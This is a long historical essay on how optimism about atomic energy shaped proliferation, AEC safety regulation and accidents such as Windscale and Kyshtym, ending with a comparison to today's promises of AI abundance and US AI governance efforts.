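India's test shows that a civilian export can lead to a bomb, and political scientists have tried to work out how often that happens by comparing many countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. The pattern held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

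A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign many civilian nuclear agreements, so the agreements could predict a weapons programme without causing it. Statistical controls for threats and wealth reduce this problem, but they can't measure what a head of government privately wants.

Four other scholars replied in the same journal the next year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, published a book that year linking the spread of weapons to what he called sensitive assistance, a much narrower group of transfers consisting of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If he is right, sharing the chemistry of plutonium was a much bigger mistake than selling a university a small reactor. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid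 from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also carries out nuclear inspections. They found that countries receiving its aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to reprocessing, were more likely to seek weapons.

Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000, he asked whether a country with a nuclear power station was more likely to start a weapons programme the following year.

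| Status of power reactors | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| One operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |

The first two rows suggest that power stations make no difference or even help to prevent weapons programmes, while the last two suggest that they more than double the risk. Both comparisons depend on very few events. The 0.51 percent in the third row represents four weapons programmes, and the 0.17 percent in the first represents one. One of the four was in Iran, where the power project had stopped during the war with Iraq by the time the weapons work began. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

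Miller then adjusted for wealth, industry, alliances and conflicts. In seven of his nine models, countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely to seek weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In one of the other two models, nuclear power raised the odds by about 40 percent, while an industrial economy multiplied them by about seven. Among countries that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

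He acknowledges that so few cases make it hard to detect an effect. A moderate harmful effect might therefore not show up clearly in his data, although he is right that the data give no support for a strong one.

His explanation is that power stations make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They attract spies and inspectors. In sixty declassified assessments of fifteen countries seeking weapons, American intelligence underestimated the weapons programme in 51.5 percent of assessments of countries without power reactors, but in only 14.8 percent of assessments of countries that had or were building them. Power stations also give other governments something to cut off. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a power programme and in 8.9 percent if they did not.

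Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including many that covered training or research. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller deliberately left out research reactors, partly because he thought it nearly circular to ask whether nuclear knowledge helps a country build nuclear weapons. His result is therefore weak evidence about sales like CIRUS, and most of the early exports under Atoms for Peace were research reactors and training. Fuhrmann's study is more relevant for judging the 1950s programme, though its causal claim is less secure.

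### Would refusal have worked?

Leonard Weiss, who helped write the American export law of 1978, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 that Atoms for Peace had clearly sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Lavoy accepts this but calls it incomplete, because the same programme produced the Agency, safeguards and the expectation that countries should go without the bomb. He credits these with detecting and stopping diversions in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

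Secrecy had not worked particularly well before 1953, since the Soviet Union and Britain both tested bombs while American law forbade nuclear exports. After 1953 the United States was no longer the only possible supplier. Canada built CIRUS, and in the late 1950s France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. India opened its own heavy-water plant in 1962, so an American refusal to supply heavy water would probably have delayed CIRUS by a few years at most. Suppliers seldom refused. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), a second study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries gave nuclear aid mainly for strategic reasons and that concern about the spread of weapons explained very little of the pattern of aid.

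Exports did give the United States some control over customers that kept needing them. In the 1950s Sweden planned to make plutonium for bombs in its nuclear power programme. Its first reactors used American heavy water under an agreement for peaceful use, and it then chose a type of reactor that needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspection. Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb for several reasons, including the risk to its electricity plans. In 1977 most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American demands wanted to accept them, because Taiwan expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel (Miller).

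India's position was different because CIRUS ran on Indian uranium and needed nothing further from its suppliers. Canada and the United States had only one chance to insist on inspection, before they delivered the reactor and the heavy water, and they did not take it. They could have asked for the terms India later accepted at Tarapur. Bhabha might have refused and built a reactor without their help, but that would have taken longer, and both governments would have learned something about his plans from his refusal.

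Optimism about atomic energy helps explain why the suppliers let that chance pass, since officials thought they were giving a poor country something it badly needed. Competition with Moscow probably mattered more. The United States offered heavy water early and without requiring inspections because it wanted to be first, and a government with no hopes for atomic power could have made the same offer to keep India friendly.

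In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a list of eight that could acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Alliances and the American promise to defend Germany and Japan probably did as much as inspections to keep the number that low, but inspections gave those two countries' neighbours a reason to believe that they had kept their promises not to build weapons.

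## Did optimism delay control of the risks? What historians conclude

For hazards that officials or legislators eventually controlled, the delay after the first documented warning ranged from none to more than fourteen years.

| Case | Promise | First documented warning | First binding rule or independent check | Years between | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech | A shared fuel bank would shrink atomic stockpiles | September 1953: Strauss doubts it would slow the Soviet build-up | None: the fuel bank never reduced arsenals | – | – |
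| Cheap power | Electricity "too cheap to meter" | 1951: General Electric's research director calls it "expensive power" | 1954: utility executives object in public | 3 | Strauss's speech |
| Reactor licence | A breeder reactor near Detroit would show what private industry could build | June 1956: the Safeguards Committee expresses doubts | September 1957: compulsory hearings and published safety reports | 1.2 | Anger in Congress over the permit |
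| Accident study | A major accident was very unlikely | June 1955: insurers warn of a possible catastrophe | September 1957: the Safeguards Committee becomes permanent by law | 2.2 | Companies' refusal to run reactors uninsured |
| Fallout | Weapons tests posed no significant risk | 1953: the AEC identifies strontium-90 as the critical long-range hazard | October 1963: treaty against atmospheric tests | 10 | Public alarm, and the Cuban missile crisis |
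| Radioisotopes | Cures for cancer | 1920s: deaths of radium-dial painters | August 1946: approval required from the first shipment | 0 from the start of the programme | The earlier deaths |
| Reactor exports | Peaceful reactors for friendly countries | September 1955: Rabi warns about India | March 1970: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 14.5 | China's bomb of 1964 |

These figures depend heavily on which events mark the start and end of each delay. The delay for the accident study is short because Congress acted in 1957, but in 1965 the AEC estimated that an accident could be much worse, and it kept that estimate from the public for eight years. If the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 review counts as the first outside check on fallout, the delay falls from ten years to three, although the academy could not see all of the AEC's data. For exports, the delay could be from five months to 24 years,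 depending on which warning and rule are counted.

Still, the biggest promises did not bring the longest delays. Radioisotopes carried the most emotional promise, but users needed approval from the first day. Weapons tests offered civilians very little, and there was no binding limit on fallout for ten years. Delays were shorter when someone who wanted a rule could withhold something valuable. Insurers could refuse to cover a reactor, and the AEC could stop a hospital's next delivery of iodine, but families downwind of a test had nothing to withhold. Seven famous cases are too few to prove this pattern, particularly since the same Act of Congress ended two of the delays.

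### Promotion and safety inside the AEC

Daniel Ford's *The cult of the atom* (1982) gives the harshest verdict on the agency. Ford had been executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, where he and his colleagues filed hundreds of Freedom of Information requests for AEC records. He argues that the agency had alarming data about reactor hazards by the late 1950s but went on to license larger and larger plants, gambling that its scientists would solve the problems in time. When the scientists instead found more problems, senior officials suppressed their reports and pressed them to keep quiet.

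The evidence most relevant to optimism appears in *Bureaucratic Blindness* (1982), the Harvard Crimson's review of Ford's book. AEC scientists counted on having answers to the known hazards by the time the plants under construction began to run. One of the agency's engineers called this "the triumph of hope over reason". The reviewer thought Ford was undoubtedly biased but found his documents overwhelming.

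Stephen Hilgartner, Richard Bell and Rory O'Connor published *Nukespeak* the same year. They argue that the people who developed nuclear technology shared beliefs that filtered out unwelcome information, and that a soothing vocabulary reinforced those beliefs. *Life and death after Trinity*, Adams's 1984 review of both books, gives an example from Ford in which a publicist at the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric wanted the industry to avoid "objectionable words" such as "scram", the engineers' term for an emergency shutdown. Adams praises the detail in *Nukespeak* but says the book does not explain what political purpose the language served. Euphemisms are also weak evidence of delay, because people can use bland words about a hazard they are working hard to control.

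According to Adams, Ford found that the AEC relied on safety data from companies and left those companies to carry out rules they had helped to write.

Ford's case is weaker for the early 1950s. He cites the physicist Edward Teller, who told a congressional committee in 1953 that reactors could not be expected to keep running without a fatal accident, and that a release of radioactive material in a city would be disastrous. According to The Harvard Crimson, the AEC paid little attention to such warnings for nearly twenty years. But Teller had chaired the AEC's own reactor-safety panel, set up in 1947. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, says that the early commissioners followed his advice to hold nuclear power to a higher standard than other industries, partly because they feared that an accident would turn the public against atomic power. Their hopes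 for the technology may therefore have made them more careful.

Mazuzan and Walker worked from the same agency's files and concluded that it took safety seriously but gave more time, attention and money to promotion. They say this was partly because officials could point to a finished reactor or a growing list of isotope users as proof of success, while good regulation meant only that no accident happened. Officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors.

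In late 1960 the commissioners estimated that they spent between a sixth and a third of their time on regulation. The *Book Review* essay puts the early regulatory division at about 1 percent of the AEC's budget, and says that its staff often had to consult colleagues whose job was to promote nuclear power. The budget share does not prove neglect, since reviewing a reactor costs much less than building one. It is more worrying that the reviewers depended on promoters for technical advice, because this made it hard for them to form an independent opinion.

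The permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, is the best test of whether optimism overrode a warning. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied in January 1956 to build the reactor, which was designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The Safeguards Committee sent the AEC a cautionary letter on 6 June, but the commissioners issued the construction permit on 4 August. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the commissioners gave more weight to their vision of an advanced plant than to the committee's reservations.

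So the commissioners knew of the doubts, could have waited and went ahead for the sake of the programme. In their defence, the construction permit did not allow the company to run the reactor, and the commissioners expected further research to settle the doubts before anyone loaded fuel. Labour unions challenged the permit in court and won in 1960, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the AEC in June 1961. The reactor partly melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. The accident harmed nobody outside the plant.

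Rules on where to build reactors followed a similar course. The AEC proposed site criteria in 1959 and withdrew them that September after criticism. Companies wanted to build near the cities that would use the electricity, and argued that safety equipment could make up for the shorter distance. The AEC adopted their position in its revised criteria of 1962. It had accepted the expert committee's radiation limits for workers much more quickly, and those limits rested on a broad scientific consensus. Mazuzan and Walker found that industry's interests and the AEC's promotional aims had the most influence where consensus and operating experience were lacking.

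### The proposal to split the agency

In March 1961 two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, published a year-long study for the University of Michigan Law School. They concluded that Congress should move regulation into a separate agency. When asked about the study at a press conference, President Kennedy said he thought there was a "fair balance today" between development and regulation. The Joint Committee's staff called separation too extreme at such an early stage of atomic development.

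The Joint Committee collected 33 written opinions from industry and universities, and few supported a separate agency. The committee's staff wanted an expert board inside the AEC, because the examiner who presided over licensing hearings was a lawyer with no technical training. The AEC resisted until one of its commissioners, Loren Olson, admitted that the examiner already had a technical adviser. James Ramey, the staff director, asked half-jokingly, "What if you gave him one more technical assistant and called it a Board?" Congress created such boards in August 1962, but the commissioners appointed the members and could overrule the boards.

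Congress separated the two jobs in a 1974 law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, nearly fourteen years after the Michigan study. The wish to help a young industry is a documented reason for the delay in creating an independent regulator, but it was not the only one. Budget officials thought the Joint Committee would oppose some reforms mainly to keep its control over the AEC. Officials had also made some improvements to the existing system, since the boards brought technical knowledge into licensing.

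Wellock's findings in *Safe Enough?* are unflattering to the AEC, even though he works for its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and official historians can be criticised for going easy on their employers. Hamblin, reviewing the book in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?* (2023), concluded that the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often gave way to industry. Ford, who reviewed it for *The New Yorker* in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (2022), observes that agencies are relaxed about their in-house historians because the histories appear so long after the events. Ford and the official historians now agree on much of what happened. They differ mainly over whether the officials acted in bad faith or were sincere people in a badly designed agency.

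### Experts, fears and foreign governments

Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991) uses the AEC's internal memoranda to study how experts gained political influence after the Second World War and lost it in the 1970s. In his account, specialists argued seriously about reactor safety, but for years only inside agencies closed to outsiders. As more agencies and more kinds of specialists became involved, experts took their disagreements into public hearings, where citizens learned of them.

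This helps explain why the AEC's files contain so many frank warnings while its public statements were so confident. It also makes optimism a smaller part of the explanation for the delay. Pessimists who decided everything among themselves might have chosen stricter rules, but the people at risk would still have had no say.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, described how the government of the 1950s tried to counter dread of the bomb with hopeful messages about energy, farming and peace. He thinks its secretive "Father knows best" attitude backfired once people became angry about fallout. His evidence comes largely from films, fiction and newspapers. According to a North Coast Journal review of one of his books, writers imagined both a gleaming atomic city and an empty,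 ruined one decades before Hiroshima.

Stories can show what people hoped and feared, but not why an official delayed a rule. Still, one motive that can be inferred from Weart's argument fits the records. When the AEC's safety staff opposed Harold Knapp's study of iodine in milk, and when the agency withheld the 1965 accident estimate, officials were worried about the public's reaction. They may have been influenced less by hopes of abundance than by the belief that frightened people would reject atomic energy altogether.

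Boyer had reached a related conclusion about the late 1940s, when hopeful publicity was meant to calm people who feared the bomb. He provides good evidence of that purpose, but his detailed account ends in 1950, before the AEC had licensed any private reactor or tested a hydrogen bomb. His evidence supports the claim that optimism shaped public attention much better than the claim that it delayed the later rules.

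In *The Wretched Atom*, published on Rorotoko, Oregon State University historian Jacob Hamblin explains that the "cornucopian" promise of nuclear plenty began as American propaganda aimed at countries threatened by famine, drought and disease. Other governments then took it up to modernise their economies, seek energy independence or hide work on a bomb.

According to Li (2022), in *Review*, Hamblin found that American officials steered India, Brazil and Argentina towards isotopes for farming and medicine in the 1940s. This suited the United States because isotopes were a by-product of its weapons plants, and countries using them would not compete with it for uranium. Studies cited in Hamblin's book found no significant difference between the effects of X-rays and atomic radiation on plant growth, so atomic radiation offered farmers little that X-rays, an older technology, could not. Hamblin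 calls the vision of atomic plenty "a creative distraction" from the Eisenhower administration's lack of progress on disarmament.

Recipient governments made their own choices. Matsutarō Shōriki, whose *Yomiuri* newspaper had backed the American exhibition in Tokyo, turned to Britain for a power station in 1957 when the Americans seemed unwilling to supply one. Johnson, in *Book Reviews*, praises Hamblin's use of the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization, which few historians had consulted.

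Hamblin's evidence shows that many governments had their own uses for the promise of atomic energy, and so their own reasons to resist inspection, as Homi Bhabha did in India. But some of the conduct Hamblin criticises also reduced the spread of weapons. Offering isotopes to poor countries and power stations to rich ones struck critics at the time as colonial, with good reason, but a country with isotopes and no reactor could not make plutonium.

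### Secrecy, weapons, rivalry and uncertainty

If optimism was the main cause of delay, delays should have shortened as the optimism faded. Mazuzan and Walker show that much of the optimism had faded by 1962. The Kennedy administration looked to space for prestige, and the AEC defended atomic power mainly as a future source of energy. That November, the AEC sent Kennedy a report urging faster development, but his advisers thought it read more like promotion than the rigorous assessment he had asked for.

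Lilienthal, who had done much to spread the hopeful view in the 1940s, had changed his mind too. In a lecture at Princeton in February 1963, he said the peaceful atom had become "a minor part" of the old world instead of creating a new one. He wanted the country to stop trying to "force-feed" atomic energy. The Joint Committee questioned him with open hostility in April, and one of its members, Chet Holifield, told him privately, "You have hurt the program, hurt it badly."

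By then companies had money invested, and the AEC and the Joint Committee had budgets and reputations to protect, so they all had reason to want growth even if they no longer believed in an age of plenty. The earlier optimism had helped to create these interests, so it partly explains why the AEC stayed both promoter and regulator for another twelve years, but it is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

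Military competition explains the delay over fallout much better than optimism does. It also explains much of the failure to protect uranium miners, which Mazuzan and Walker call the one exception to a good early safety record. Doctors had known for decades that miners in central Europe who breathed radioactive gas from uranium ore often died of lung cancer. Federal and state officials agreed on a recommended limit for American mines in 1955, but the federal government did not impose a binding one until 1967. The AEC bought the ore for its weapons and argued that its legal powers began only once the ore had left the ground. State governments were responsible for the miners' safety but did little to protect them. Hopes for civilian atomic energy played almost no part in this delay.

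Secrecy also contributed to the delay by preventing outsiders from catching officials' poor decisions, though it did not give officials a reason to do harm. The 1965 accident estimate is the clearest case of information kept secret to promote nuclear power, while the early fallout data were secret mostly for military reasons. If the AEC had been open but equally optimistic, it would probably have faced demands for stricter reactor reviews several years earlier.

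Commercial and national rivalry can look like optimism, because both make people hurry. But people who expect abundance can wait a few years for it, unless they fear that a rival will win the market first. The early sale of heavy water to India and the pressure on the AEC to produce a working power station soon after Britain's look more like rivalry than optimism.

Scientists were also uncertain about reactor accidents and the effects of small doses of radiation, but this uncertainty did not determine whether the AEC would be too cautious or not cautious enough. Its engineers sometimes chose caution. For instance, they required a reactor to survive the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe with the power out and a critical part broken.

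At other times they were much too hopeful. The *Book Review* essay reports that in late 1971 AEC staff put the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core at one in 100 million per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors could expect one such accident in a million years. The accident at Three Mile Island happened less than eight years later. The staff had no comparable record of accidents from which to derive so small a number, and the agency had by then been promising the public for nearly two decades that reactors would be safe. With so little evidence to constrain the estimate, optimism could have affected it.

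### Windscale and Kyshtym

Accidents in Britain and the Soviet Union, less than two weeks apart, allow a comparison with countries that shared the hopes but had different institutions. In October 1957 fuel caught fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, that made plutonium for British bombs. Workers had been heating its graphite to release energy that had built up during operation. They found the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day. Radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farms, and for several weeks the authorities had milk from about 200 square miles poured away. Filters on the chimney, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on despite colleagues' doubts, prevented a worse release. Later estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from about 30 to about 100.

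Britain was at least as hopeful about atomic power as the United States. The Queen had opened Calder Hall, a nuclear power station beside Windscale, a year before the fire, and in March 1957 the government tripled its plans for more. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a shortened account of the inquiry into the fire mainly because he was worried about weapons. He was trying to persuade the Americans to resume sharing nuclear secrets, and feared that the full report would shake their confidence. The government released the full report in January 1988.

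In 1959 Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, which required operators of civilian reactors to have a licence. Safety advice came from inspectors at the Ministry of Power, which was separate from the Atomic Energy Authority that had built Windscale. Britain thus separated licensing from its main atomic agency some fifteen years before the United States did, although the ministry also wanted the power stations built. The Windscale fire gave the government a strong reason to act, and so did the electricity boards' new reactors, which would have needed insurance and some system of licensing anyway.

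The Act did not apply to the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, including Windscale, so inspectors could license new power stations but not the kind of reactor that had burned. As with American weapons tests, the government regulated civilian operators before it regulated itself.

The Soviet accident happened on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals near the town of Kyshtym. The cooling failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste, which dried out, heated up and exploded. The wind carried some of the contents about 300 kilometres. Over the next two years, the authorities moved roughly 10,000 people without telling them the real reason. Many had lived on contaminated land for months before they were moved.

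Soviet leaders also promoted the peaceful atom, and opened a small power station at Obninsk in 1954. But Soviet newspapers could not report the explosion, and legislators could not hold hearings on it. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as "rubbish". The Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989, 32 years after it happened. The American Central Intelligence Agency had received reports of it by about 1960 and kept them secret. Critics suspect that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, although it may simply have been protecting its sources.

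All three governments were hopeful about atomic power and put weapons first. They differed most in how much outsiders could find out and do, and silence lasted longest in the country where outsiders could do least. This is a good reason to rank secrecy above optimism as a cause of delay. The comparison is rough, however, because Windscale and Mayak were weapons plants, so their accidents don't show how a government would treat a hazard that came only from civilian power.

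### Did the promises backfire?

Optimism may also have led to stricter control later, by eroding public trust in the AEC. The earliest good evidence concerns radioactive waste. In May 1959 an AEC hearing examiner favoured letting a company dump low-level waste in the Gulf of Mexico. The waste was only mildly radioactive, but many people already doubted the AEC because of the fallout dispute, and the plan caused an uproar. Mazuzan and Walker found that the agency stopped issuing licences for ocean dumping in 1960, largely because of the outcry.

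The public took longer to lose confidence in reactors. Wellock told the workshop recorded by the National Academies that the industry and its regulators first asked people to trust the experts. In the mid-1960s the Safeguards Committee concluded that a meltdown in one of the new, larger reactors could break through the containment building. The AEC then had to admit that a disaster was possible, and it turned to statistics comparing the risks of nuclear power with everyday risks. These did not persuade many people either, especially after reviewers found problems with the method.

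The dispute over emergency cooling was worse for the AEC. Tests on a small model suggested that, after a pipe broke, water pumped in to cool the fuel might flow straight out through the break. The *Book Review* essay says the AEC at first concealed the results in the hope that more research would reverse them. Opponents of nuclear power found out and used the doubts to hold up dozens of licences. After hearings in 1972, the AEC imposed new cooling standards, and Indian Point 1, an older reactor near New York, closed because it could not practically meet them.

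Regulation was tightening well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 1976 the government had ordered 64 changes to one plant, and most of the guides that told companies how to satisfy the safety rules date from 1970 to 1978. Cohen and Lichter also observed, in their 1983 article *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, that regulation had become tougher as public opinion soured.

Both trends could have had other causes. Reactors became much larger and regulators learned more about how they could fail, which would have required even a trusted agency to write new rules. New environmental laws and the Vietnam War made Americans more sceptical of government in general. The regulators were also overwhelmed. Between 1965 and 1970 their caseload grew by about 600 percent and their staff by about 50 percent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. They often raised safety problems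 only after construction had begun, when changes were most expensive. Optimism had encouraged the rush of orders that helped to cause this overload. The overload is a simpler explanation than a loss of trust for how optimism led to costly regulation.

The harm the backlash did to the industry is even harder to judge. Wellock attributes the cancellation of at least 120 planned plants to a combination of public anxiety, regulatory pressure and higher construction costs, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*. At the workshop he added that utilities had rejected or closed most plants for economic reasons. According to a separate National Academies study, only some of the causes of opposition are specific to nuclear power, and the strength of opposition varies by place and time. France built most of its reactors in the late 1970s and 1980s under a government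 that promoted them just as eagerly and told the public little, so overselling does not always stop an industry.

The evidence for a backlash is fairly strong where officials had given assurances about safety and people later learned what those officials had known, but much weaker for the promise of cheap electricity. The new rules of the 1970s dealt with cooling, fire, earthquakes and waste heat, and the people who demanded them were mostly worried about accidents and pollution rather than their electricity bills. Expensive plants did disappoint the utilities that ordered them, and M. V. Ramana, a critic of nuclear power who also spoke at the workshop, counts false claims about cost among the ways the industry oversold itself.

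## Promises of AI abundance compared with the atomic promises

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thought that with both of them, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. At a conference in Washington in March 2026, he again said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", but this time he called it an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*.

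Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, has made a similar promise about disease. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He hoped that disease would sound to his friends' children "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". Strauss had said much the same in 1954 about famine and the children of that time.

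Amodei gives more reasons than Strauss did. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign that talent is scarce. He thinks AI that could do a biologist's whole job would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He also names limits, such as the months or years that animal and human experiments take, and doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

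Radioisotopes are a useful comparison, because they were a new way to measure living things. They quickly proved valuable in research, but most of the hoped-for cures never came. Amodei could reply that isotopes were a single tool, while he is describing AI that could invent the tools and run the experiments. His forecast is also hard to test, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when such AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

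### What intelligence costs

Altman also told the Washington conference that people would buy intelligence from his company "on a meter", as they do electricity or water. So he presumably means very low prices rather than unlimited use for a flat fee. AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word.

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Reactors, by contrast, became more expensive to build. AI companies also had a working product and hundreds of millions of users when Altman made his promise, while the United States had no civilian atomic power station when Strauss made his.

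But customers want finished work, and newer models often produce many tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls by 90 percent but a task needs 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Studies differ on which effect is larger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the longest tasks each new AI system could complete and found signs that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising.

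Gundlach's group and Ord could both be right, because the group held the difficulty of the work constant and Ord let it increase. Answers of 2023 quality now cost almost nothing, but a company that always wants the most capable system may pay more over time.

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity would power nearly 20,000 queries. The utility executives who objected to Strauss's speech would have recognised that electricity is only part of the cost of running a data centre, just as uranium was only part of the cost of atomic power. The buildings and chips also cost money. Altman's forecast allows for this by assuming that machines will one day build data centres cheaply. Unless they do, most of the cost would remain even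 with free electricity.

For now, the construction requires a great deal of borrowed money. Gizmodo recalls that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected a federal "backstop" for the company's data centres, and that Altman thought the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". Both later backed away from the idea. It resembled the Price-Anderson Act in asking the public to carry a private industry's largest risks, but that law set aside money for people whom a reactor might injure, while a backstop would mainly have protected lenders. For people harmed by AI, Congress is considering lawsuits rather than a fund. Two of the bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, would let the victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. (An agent is an AI system that carries out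 a long series of steps on its own.)

### Who checks the developers

The AEC had to both promote atomic power and protect the public from it. No American agency has both duties for AI, because none licenses AI models. Developers decide under their own written policies whether a model is safe enough to release. Each company therefore faces the AEC's conflict between growth and caution, with investors applying the pressure that the Joint Committee once did.

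On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that each company promised controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

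The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

An auditor who sees all the evidence may still lack independence, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. The insurers who studied reactors in 1955 were better placed, since they would lose their own money if they misjudged the danger. California is trying to address part of this problem with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

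The federal body that most resembles the AEC is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It must ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in AI and report on the risks within 120 days. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies. Unlike the AEC, the force cannot license anything, so its two aims are less likely to conflict over a particular product. The White House has also taken up publicity, ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term meant to capture the technology's "promise". In one poll, 9 percent of respondents preferred the new name and 53 percent the old one.

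AI developers face binding rules from outside the US federal government. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand technical documents from makers of general-purpose AI models. Several American states require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. States had much less power over reactors. When Minnesota tried to set stricter limits on a nuclear plant's radioactive releases, federal courts ruled in the early 1970s that only the Atomic Energy Commission could regulate them.

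Congress is now arguing about whether to limit the states in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would have barred states from adding new requirements that developers undergo audits, report incidents and disclose risks. In November one of its two main sponsors, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, proposed letting states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

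Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outsiders. It would also override some state laws. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

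Daniel Ford complained that nuclear companies carried out rules they had helped to write, and Anthropic's draft is open to the same complaint. A developer knows more than most legislators about how its models can fail, so its advice is useful, but it also has an interest in where the thresholds are set. Under the draft's standard, the damage done by the models behind the 2026 incidents would not have been enough for the government to stop any of them, although the government could have argued that worse was likely.

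### Selling AI abroad

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete AI systems, including chips, models and the software that runs on them. As with Atoms for Peace, the United States wanted other countries to build on American technology before a rival could supply its own, though the rival was now China instead of the Soviet Union.

Official documents about AI and trade also promise prosperity, though in duller language than Eisenhower's. The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* says AI "promises to power a new era of industry" and could help small firms as well as factories. Governments that joined the *Pax Silica Declaration*, an agreement about supply chains, affirmed their commitment to "mutual prosperity", a phrase that also appears in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. These texts are mostly about minerals,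 energy, chips and investment, and their language is closer to that of ordinary trade policy than to Strauss's forecast of an end to famine.

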